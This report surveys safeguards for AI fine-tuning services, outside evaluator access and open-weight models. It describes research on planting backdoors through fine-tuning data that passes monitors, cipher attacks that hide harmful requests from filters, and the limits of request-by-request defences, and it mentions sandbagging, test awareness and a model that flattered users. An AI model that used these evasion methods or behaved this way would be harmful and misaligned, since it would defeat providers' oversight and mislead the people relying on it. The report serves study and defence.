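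The filter can only catch harm that shows in the text. Henderson and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples, none flagged by moderation tools, was enough to produce models that answered a broad range of harmful requests.

An attacker can also learn what a filter lets through. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The team deliberately gave the attacker an advantage, and Anthropic uses such monitors alongside other defences. A customer of a fine-tuning service would probably find this harder, since an outsider may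 see only whether the provider accepts a file, and every rejection gives the provider a reason to look at the account. Even so, passing a good monitor is weak evidence that a file is safe.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that examples that do almost nothing by themselves can plant a hidden behaviour once someone adds clean data. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 answers they kept contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on these answers never replied in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on the combined data replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

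Their explanation starts from an ambiguity. In the 5,000 poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training could tie German to either one, and it favours the task. An everyday question about Michael contains no number task, so no German appears. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The team put this into a simple regression model:

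L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

L is the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the name. P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is to tie the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, during training. With the team's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. The model fits the shape of the results, but it can't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean data.

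The effect was smaller when the team trained for misbehaviour instead of something harmless like answering in German. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating a grader, each with a prompt that asked it to cheat. Under the same prompt, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate reached 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary one.

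A provider that tests a file's suspicious examples separately from the rest could therefore approve a file that plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. The language-model experiments used two small open models, so the percentages are weak evidence about a large commercial one. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as a template that only one source uses, but they haven't tested this.

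### Constraining the training

A provider can also make the training itself less likely to damage refusals. The simplest way is to mix its own examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal, into the customer's file. The service then minimises

total loss = customer's loss + λ × safety loss

where λ sets how much the refusals count. A provider can also restrict the directions in which the weights move, limit the learning rate and the number of epochs, or repeat some of its safety training afterwards.

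Here honest customers get a lower-quality model. A large λ preserves the refusals but limits how well the variant learns the task, and it may teach the variant to refuse too much. The insurer, for example, could get a model that won't write to a customer about a suspected arson.

Published results give little reason to hope that the problem can be fixed at this stage alone. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work, led by Jan Dubiński, on three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training the model further on helpful and harmless answers, and using a training prompt that openly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model ties the behaviour to that prompt. All three suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt contained cues from the training data, which an attacker who wrote that data would know.

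Li and colleagues also found that how well a defence works depends on the model's architecture and on how much safety training it started with. The λ that protected one model may not protect its successor, so a provider has to repeat the tests for every model it offers.

### Testing the finished variant

When a fine-tuning job ends, the provider can compare the fine-tuned model with the original before the customer deploys it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft both run safety evaluations at this point. Testing with a fixed list of harmful requests will expose a model that has stopped refusing altogether, but not one that misbehaves only when a request contains a secret phrase or is encoded.

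Egler and colleagues therefore set up an agent, Claude Sonnet 4, as an auditor. It could read the training file, question both models, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests and write short programs. It could also adapt the test to whatever attack it suspected. If the file seemed to teach a cipher, for example, the auditor could work out the cipher, use it to encode a harmful question and see which model understood. Finally, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

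The team tried this on eight malicious and five harmless variants of OpenAI models, auditing each variant 20 times. The training data for all eight attacks had passed basic moderation. The table shows how many audits flagged a malicious variant when the team set the score threshold to allow false alarms in 1% or 5% of the audits of harmless variants.

| What the auditor could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
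|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, questions, adapted test and a summary of the whole file | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| File, questions, adapted test, summary and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

In the fifth row, an extra tool cut the detection rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, which looks odd. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate is a single audit, and a few high scores for those jobs can sharply lower the detection rate. The headline figure of 56.2% is fragile for the same reason. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the three auditors with the most tools have almost equal detection rates.

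Repeating the audit helped. Ten auditors with only the file and questions, reporting to an eleventh, caught 49.4% with no false alarms, against 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. Repetition also multiplies the cost, which the team already considers an obstacle to using such agents in practice.

In some of the false alarms, the auditor had found real damage that nobody intended. One variant, trained on harmless Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request, though its answers were neither very helpful nor coherent. Another was trained on data from the Alpaca collection, which can weaken refusals by accident. Closing these customers' accounts would be absurd, but they would want to know about the damage. Henderson and colleagues recommend telling customers that safety may not survive fine-tuning, and they give the example of a school app whose maker doesn't know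 that the training removed the protections. Sending audit results to customers would make some of a provider's false alarms useful.

Another method examines the variant's activations instead of its training file or its answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the original and the variant on 10 to 30 ordinary prompts and subtracts one model's activations from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into separate features, then helps remove differences that only concern writing style. The score is the squared size of the remaining difference. A host can calculate it because it has both sets of weights, and the customer loses little privacy because the host needn't read their data.

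In Parekh's main experiment, the score separated contaminated from clean variants almost perfectly, even when harmful medical advice made up only 1% of the training data. A method that looked for harm in the generated text detected nothing below 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona didn't raise the score. These results are impressive for a method that needs no labelled examples, but the model had only half a billion parameters. When Parekh tried four models of up to 2 billion parameters at 5% contamination, the method worked well on three, and the formula for its limits predicts that one of the four needs about 4.5% contamination before the method becomes reliable. A provider would also need to know how far a legitimate fine-tuning job normally moves the activations. That is much harder to measure for a service whose customers train models on subjects as different as tax law and Kashmiri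 than in an experiment with one kind of legitimate job.

### Reading the activations of a model in use

The provider's last chance to stop misuse comes when the customer uses the variant. The provider can run the same filters on the variant as on the original model, but the customer may have trained the variant to communicate in a way the filters can't decode. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for this problem.

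In a cipher attack, the customer fine-tunes the model to understand a code, then asks harmful questions and gets answers in that code. Some codes swap letters or turn them into numbers, and others hide the message in harmless-looking poetry. The fine-tuned model still refuses the same questions in plain English, so ordinary safety tests don't detect the problem.

CIFR contains model variants trained with seven such ciphers, along with benign variants trained for general conversation, protein science and imitating a stronger model. Without the benign variants, a monitor that blocked everything would get a perfect score. All the variants are versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, so the researchers could inspect their internals as a host could. They left three ciphers out of the monitor's training to test whether it could detect unfamiliar ones.

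Their monitor is a linear probe, like the one Anthropic runs before its larger classifier. It uses the activations for the last input token at layer 32 to estimate the probability that the request is harmful. The provider could block requests that score above a threshold and send those in a middle range for further checks. The reasoning is that a coded question may look like a poem to a filter, but the variant has to decode the question to answer it, so its activations should contain some trace of the meaning.

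The team compared the probe with three other monitors: OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate Claude model instructed to watch for coded messages, and the variant itself, which judged its own input. The table shows the share of harmful coded requests that each monitor caught for the three unfamiliar ciphers and for a poetry cipher that the probe had seen in training.

| Monitor | Letter swap (new) | Poetry (new) | Grid cipher (new) | Poetry (seen in training) |
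|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate Claude model | 100% | 80.7% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Variant judging itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% | 87.4% |
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 100% |

The claim of more than 99% accuracy fairly summarizes the average, but the probe missed about 3% of requests in one new cipher. When trained only on plain text, it did badly on unfamiliar ciphers, but adding a single family of ciphers to its training improved it a great deal.

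The benchmark tests the cipher variants only on harmful requests, because the team left harmless use of a malicious variant undefined. A monitor that flagged all enciphered text would therefore do as well on those variants as one that recognised harm, so the result doesn't show whether the probe detects harm or just unusual text. For many services this wouldn't matter, since few honest customers need a secret code, but it would matter to a customer with an unusual data format.

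Youstra and colleagues also repeatedly found and removed the direction in the activations that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They could do this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy in telling the two apart. This seems to fit poorly with the earlier finding that a single direction controls refusal in open chat models, though recognising harm is different from refusing to help. An attacker can't defeat such monitors by erasing one direction, but any one probe may miss harmful requests that differ from harmless ones along other directions.

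Nobody attacked the probe itself in these tests. An attacker who knows the provider uses one might design training data to disturb the activations it reads. This is harder on a hosted service than with downloaded weights because the customer can't see the activations, but the customer still controls the data that shapes them. Youstra and colleagues describe the rate of false alarms only as low to moderate. Because a probe takes almost no compute to run, it affects honest customers mainly through the occasional blocked request and the knowledge that the provider is monitoring their traffic.

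### When every item is harmless

The moderation filter, the separate Claude model and the probe all judge one request at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that no defence of this kind can guarantee safety. They built attacks in which every training example and every later exchange is harmless by itself and resembles the model's normal output. The harmful information lies in the pattern across many of these items, and the provider could not block them without also blocking ordinary output.

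They tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and obtained answers to harmful multiple-choice questions. Their attacks also got past an improved monitor they had designed, which had caught other fine-tuning attacks. The answer to a multiple-choice question carries very little information, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could get long instructions this way, or run an agent. But it does give reason to doubt that a better classifier will eventually stop these attacks. Youstra and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train their probes against this class of attack.

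Davies and colleagues recommend research on defences that look at many items together. A host is well placed to build them because it can compare a customer's training file with everything the fine-tuned model later writes. The auditing agent already does part of this when it reads a whole file and tests a theory about its purpose. But these defences need records that some customers won't let a provider keep.

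### Ten malicious jobs in ten thousand

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. The following numbers are an illustration, not data from any provider. Suppose customers submit 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious. The provider's check catches 99% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. On average it flags 9.9 malicious jobs and 99.9 honest ones, so about 10 of 110 flags are real. In general, the share of real flags is

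dm / (dm + f(1 − m))

where m is the share of jobs that are malicious, d the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of honest jobs that it flags. Here that is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or 9%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the provider closes accounts automatically, it will punish about 100 honest customers to stop 10 attackers. If staff review each flag, they only have to check 110 jobs instead of 10,000. Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving detection. Cutting the false-alarm rate f to 0.1% would make half of the flags correct, while raising the detection rate d from 99% to 100% would change almost nothing.

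At the auditing agent's 56.2% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, about 6 of 106 flags would be real and 4 malicious jobs would go through. If each attempt has an independent 56.2% chance of detection, a persistent attacker who submits three malicious jobs has an 82% chance of getting at least one past the auditor. The provider can prevent this by closing the account after the first confirmed case, so the value of the check depends partly on how well the provider knows its customers.

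A monitor on a fine-tuned model in use checks far more items, so the same 1% false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than staff could read. A provider would have to combine the weak signals from each account and investigate only the accounts that stand out.

### Is a fine-tunable model as good as open?

In a January 2024 brief, Henderson and colleagues wrote that closed models with a fine-tuning service are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile", and elsewhere they called the risks the same. Murphy and colleagues went further, describing a fine-tunable model as having an "evil twin". Both claims would be right if the model's refusals were the only safeguard against misuse.

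But the provider still runs the variant, and it keeps some form of all seven control levers.

| Control lever | What the host can still do with a fine-tuned variant | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| See use | Read the training file, the requests and the answers | Codes hide the meaning, and privacy terms may rule out keeping records |
| Screen use | Run filters and probes that the customer can't remove | The customer may have trained the variant to get past them |
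| Choose tools | Restrict the tools that run on its own machines | The customer can attach other tools, as with any API |
| Cap use | Limit jobs, requests and spending | A single answer may be enough |
| Know the user | Demand approval before training | An attacker may pose as an honest business |
| Change the model | Refuse a job, add safety training or delete the variant | Correcting the original model doesn't correct variants trained from it |
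| Withdraw access | Switch off the variant and close the account | The customer keeps the training file and every answer so far |

How well these controls answer the claim depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants a single set of dangerous instructions needs only one successful exchange, so closing the account an hour later is too late. For that person, a fine-tuning service with weak filters is nearly as good as downloaded weights. An agent that breaks into networks runs on the provider's machines at every step, so the provider has a new chance to notice the misuse each time.

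Suppose a monitor catches only 1% of harmful requests. An attacker who needs one answer will get it 99 times out of 100, but an agent that needs 500 harmful steps has only about a 0.7% chance (0.99 to the power of 500) of finishing unnoticed. This assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, and they often won't be. If the monitor can't read the attacker's code, it will miss all 500 steps. If each step looks like routine system administration, a content filter won't flag any of them. Hosting the model does help a provider control long-running agents, but only if its monitoring works against customers who have fine-tuned the model.

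Recall is the clearest difference between hosted fine-tuning and open weights. *Illusory Safety* (2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model or effectively restrict access to it. A host can delete a malicious variant when it finds one, and after discovering a new attack it can search other customers' fine-tuning jobs for the same pattern. Henderson and colleagues concede that closed models may prove easier to defend as methods improve, though with some loss of privacy.

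If a closed model is more capable than anything people can download, a version fine-tuned to remove its refusals could do more damage than an open-weight model, despite the provider's filters. The companies that sell fine-tuning currently don't offer it for their newest and strongest closed models, which limits the damage such a version could do.

### Restricting or ending the service

If a provider doesn't trust its checks, it can limit who may fine-tune, as Microsoft does by approving each customer for GPT-5. With only a few hundred vetted customers, attackers make up a smaller share of those uploading files, and staff can review each job more closely. This puts small firms and independent researchers at a disadvantage, because they may have an honest purpose but no established reputation.

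A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning. For new jobs, this is the only defence that an attacker can't get around with cleverer training data. OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service, but nothing in its published schedule suggests safety is the reason. According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI won't add new models to the service before it closes.

When a provider stops offering fine-tuning, some customers move to another service. An insurer that loses its fine-tuned model could switch to Google or put more examples into its prompts. It could also train an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider would screen the training file, test the resulting model or notice that it had lost its refusals. An attacker could do the same, so withdrawing fine-tuning denies attackers only the extra ability that a closed model has over the best open-weight one. How much withdrawal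 helps as a defence depends on the size of that gap.

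## What limits remain when outside researchers get deeper access?

Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, ask developers to remove a model's refusals, which fine-tuning services try to stop customers from doing. They also want the filters turned off, access to the model's internal values and several weeks to work. Developers have started to give small groups of outsiders some of this access without handing over the weights. In return, the outsiders accept limits such as vetting, working on supervised premises and rules about what they can publish.

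### Why evaluators want the safeguards off

If an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice server and it declines, she still doesn't know whether it could have done it, and a criminal with a good jailbreak might find out before she does. A helpful-only model will try, and if it fails after many attempts, that is much better evidence that it lacks the skill. Switching off the filters helps for the same reason, and switching them back on shows how much they block.

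*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor access can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous ability or, with too little context and too few repeat runs, to overestimate one.

Tests of agents take the most time. The evaluator has to write a scaffold, connect tools and fix whatever breaks before she can tell whether the model or her own setup caused a failure. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build scaffolds for them or repeat the ones that failed. Yet Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

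### Black-box, grey-box and white-box tests

Black-box access lets an evaluator see only a model's outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues also count access to helpful-only models and to models with their filters switched off as black-box, because these change which system the evaluator questions without showing her more of its internals. The label is therefore a poor guide to how much harm she could do, since she could get malware from a helpful-only model by asking for it in an ordinary text box.

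Black-box testing relies on samples. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it, though a popular product would produce it regularly. Grey-box access can include the log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it, and these add up:

log p(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …

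If the interface scores text that the evaluator supplies, she can submit a dangerous answer and calculate its probability from a single request. That probability applies only to the exact wording, so she would have to score several versions. Grey-box access can also include filter scores, some activations, and fine-tuning on her own data without the checks that customers face. Fine-tuning lets her estimate what an attacker could get out of the model after similar training.

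With white-box access, evaluators can read and change every activation, obtain gradients and choose the loss for fine-tuning. They can erase the direction that controls refusal and see how the model behaves, or train a probe to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box methods to find more backdoors than questioning can, even if the questioner has the whole training set. Their evidence comes from open-weight models, because in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed one.

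### How an interface returns activations and gradients

Researchers can have white-box access without a copy of the weights if the calculations run on the developer's machines. The researcher's program sends a text, a layer number and an instruction. If the instruction is to read activations, the server runs the model on the text and returns the numbers at that layer. If it is to change them, the researcher also sends a list of numbers of the same length, which the server adds at that layer before finishing the calculation. Fine-tuning works as it does in a commercial service, except that the researcher also sends a formula for the loss.

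A gradient lists how strongly each number in a set affects a result. If the result is the probability that an answer begins with "Sure", the gradient with respect to the input shows which small changes would make the model more likely to comply, which speeds up the search for jailbreaks. The server can calculate the gradient and return nothing else.

A researcher who collects enough such lists may be able to rebuild some of the weights. A typical step inside a model multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to give a new list y:

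yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + …

If one step of a model computes y = Wx, the gradient of yᵢ with respect to x is row i of the weight table W. An interface that exposed this single step would let someone recover a 4,096 by 4,096 table in 4,096 requests. A real model has many tables with other operations between them, which makes the weights harder to steal. But Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work in which token probabilities alone revealed the width of a closed model's layers, and they warn that activations and gradients could reveal more, possibly even weights.

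The host can respond by capping requests or rounding the numbers it returns. It can also run the researcher's analysis on its own machines and send back only the final statistic. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor, could protect both sides' secrets. They are still awkward to use, partly because everyone has to be online at the same time.

### Three access levels and the European code

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of access: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how long she has. They combine these into three levels, each including the one before.

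| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Outputs, chain of thought, helpful-only version, filters on or off | Adds custom fine-tuning, token probabilities, filter scores and control of sampling | Adds all activations and gradients, custom loss functions and the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, tools and permissions, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work | Adds tool configurations and the methods behind internal tests | Adds the scaffold's design, detailed training data and full internal reports |
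| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching term in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define this for a particular model. The match between levels and terms is Charnock and colleagues' own reading, and they admit that others may read the code differently. The code is more specific about time and sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got at most about a quarter of that, so their work fell short of AL1 regardless of what they could do with the model.

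For evaluating an agent, information about the product can matter as much as access to the model. An evaluator at AL1 learns which tools and permissions the product has, but she needs AL3 access to learn how the developer's scaffold writes prompts and manages the loop. The same model can perform much better in one scaffold than in another, so an evaluator who has to write her own may underestimate the product customers will use.

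More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for less of another. For example, researchers who need a month to analyse a model's activations gain little from seeing all of them for a week. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think companies could offer AL2 now.

### Evidence outside the model

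A company can cause harm with a model it never releases, for example by letting it work unattended on the company's own systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company. Besides the model and its training, auditors would see how the company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. They might then learn things that no test of the model would uncover. Computing records might reveal a training run that the company hadn't mentioned, or an engineer might say that colleagues routinely switch off a monitor because it slows them down.

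The proposal grades audits by how much the auditors must take on trust, from AAL-1, the best of current practice, to AAL-4, where auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. These assurance levels are separate from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, despite the similar names.

In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The incident strengthened the case for examining more than the finished model. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that models may detect that they are being tested, and that much of the risk depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures.

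For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was given access by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The report covered the risk from agents that the companies use themselves.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators got company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free model use.

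Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the same kind of access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. The table compares the arrangements, using the evaluators' announcements and the OpenAI terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

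| Arrangement | What the evaluators get | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, interviews with staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models and earlier versions, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
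| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internals of models in training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

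OpenAI's critics consider this much less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four were allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation.

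Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

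Goodfire's work seems to bring outsiders closer to white-box access to a closed model than anything Charnock and colleagues had found ten months earlier. But its main purpose is to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, which is useful but gives the public little independent assurance.

### Who decides what the public learns

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. METR's first results from inside the company suggest that METR has real freedom over its conclusions but less over its evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

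METR then published a finding that Anthropic may not have welcomed, that it was plausible the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the same report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from these models was low.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's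 reading of it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on judgments that outsiders can't check. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with accepted rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Other experts might interpret the same evidence differently if they could see it. Anthropic does have some reason for secrecy, since details of its training could help competitors or attackers. A private audit therefore works better for specific claims, such as whether a monitor covers every internal agent, than for an overall judgment about risk.

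OpenAI's terms leave other gaps. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted report, but the public won't see those results. This matters because nobody outside the company can test such a model through an ordinary account.

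### What takes the place of refusals and filters

An evaluator with a helpful-only model and no filters can get answers that the public can't. If she also attaches her own tools, she can let the model act on those answers for days. The developer can still log her requests, limit their number and end her access. Screening loses most of its value, however, because her legitimate requests for malware or dangerous biology would look much like an attacker's in the logs.

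The developer therefore has to know who the researcher is, as it does with customers in verified-user programmes. OpenAI must approve every member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues list further safeguards from other industries. Companies can give auditors accounts that expire automatically, show them only what their role requires and record every file they open. Companies can also keep sensitive papers in a review room, escort visitors and ban wireless connections on outside devices.

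These safeguards differ in what they can prevent. An expired account stops further requests, whereas a non-disclosure agreement only gives the company grounds to sue after a leak. A supervised room makes bulk copying difficult, but a visitor can remember a jailbreak and describe it later.

An evaluator who tests an agent on her own machines has to contain it herself, like any API customer. If she works on the developer's premises and devices, the developer can restrict the agent's network access and tools while leaving its refusals off. A helpful-only agent could then attack a practice server inside a sealed network without being able to reach a real one. This is probably the best way to test dangerous autonomy, though the evaluator has to trust the developer's equipment.

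An outside researcher may also want to hide her work from the developer. If the company can read her test questions, it could train the next model to answer them well, and the test would no longer measure anything useful. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be protected against such gaming. That protection becomes harder to provide as the developer logs more to catch dishonest evaluators.

### Leaks, misuse and theft

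The security objection to deeper access is that each evaluator is another way for secrets to leak. A leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help attackers. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a real cyberattack or try to reconstruct parts of the weights. An evaluator who reviews several companies could also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

Attackers also target evaluators' own computers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

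METR described its precautions in February (METR, 2026). It said that staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, and that only the researchers evaluating it can generate or read its answers. It also said that it checks new employees' backgrounds, restricts which programs can run on its computers and monitors its logs for signs of a break-in. It warns staff that denying having access to a model can reveal information, because people may work out the truth by elimination.

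Those who favour deeper access answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is convincing for trade secrets but weaker for helpful-only models, because a stolen model could help someone write malware in a way that stolen financial records could not. AI evaluators also lack the long record that would show how often such safeguards fail.

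Some of a developer's own employees already work with unreleased models and internal tools, so six vetted outsiders who use the same machines under the same rules add little risk. Giving dozens of organisations remote access to a helpful-only model would add more, since each would have to protect its own accounts and computers. Either arrangement takes up the developer's time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and follow common standards so that they don't have to negotiate every contract from scratch.

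### Research that still needs the weights

Researchers using a hosted model can run only the experiments that the host allows. A researcher may want to remove whole layers, shrink a model until it runs on a phone, or find out how easily someone with unlimited time could strip out its safety training. She could run the safety training experiment on a hosted copy if the developer agreed to unlimited attempts, but she wouldn't need the developer's permission if she had the weights.

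Access to weights also makes experiments easier to repeat. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent replication needs stable access to the same version of a model, but developers retire hosted versions. Someone who doubts the finding that one direction controls refusal can download the same 13 open models and look for it. Readers of METR's or Apollo's reports won't be able to repeat the work on an internal model once it is no longer available.

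The disadvantage of open weights is that findings from them may not apply to closed models. A probe that detects coded requests in Llama 3.1 70B might fail on a much stronger closed model whose developer trained it differently. Researchers can invent and compare such methods on open weights, but they need the developer's cooperation to test them on its most capable systems.

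## What can still be enforced once the weights are public?

Anyone who has downloaded a model, researcher or not, can use it without the developer's permission. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People download it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If it turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a better version, but existing copies would still work.

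The limits that remain after a model's weights are published are either built into the weights or depend on other companies, such as the sites that distribute models and the firms that run them for customers.

### The seven levers after a download

In the table, the operator is whoever runs a copy of the model.

| Control lever | What the developer can still do about a downloaded copy | What the operator can do |
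|---|---|---|
| See use | Nothing, because the requests never reach its machines | Keep logs or switch them off |
| Screen use | Publish a filter with the model | Run the filter, change it or leave it out |
| Choose tools | Recommend settings | Attach any tool and grant any permission |
| Cap use | Nothing | Run the model for as long as the hardware lasts |
| Know the user | Ask for a name before the download | Pass the file on to anyone |
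| Change the model | Publish a corrected version | Ignore it, or retrain the old one |
| Withdraw access | Remove its own download page, or sue over the licence | Keep the copy |

The last row shows the biggest difference from hosting. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it could not have withdrawn the two models in June.

In the earlier example of an agent that maintains code for ten days, the provider could stop the work by refusing the next request. If the software company runs a downloaded model instead, every request goes to its own machine, so nobody outside the company counts the calls or has an account to close. The staff choose the tools, as they did with the API, but they now also decide whether to filter the agent's commands or limit its number of steps, and they can let the job run for a year. They can require a person to approve every deletion, then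 drop the requirement on the second day because it slows the work down.

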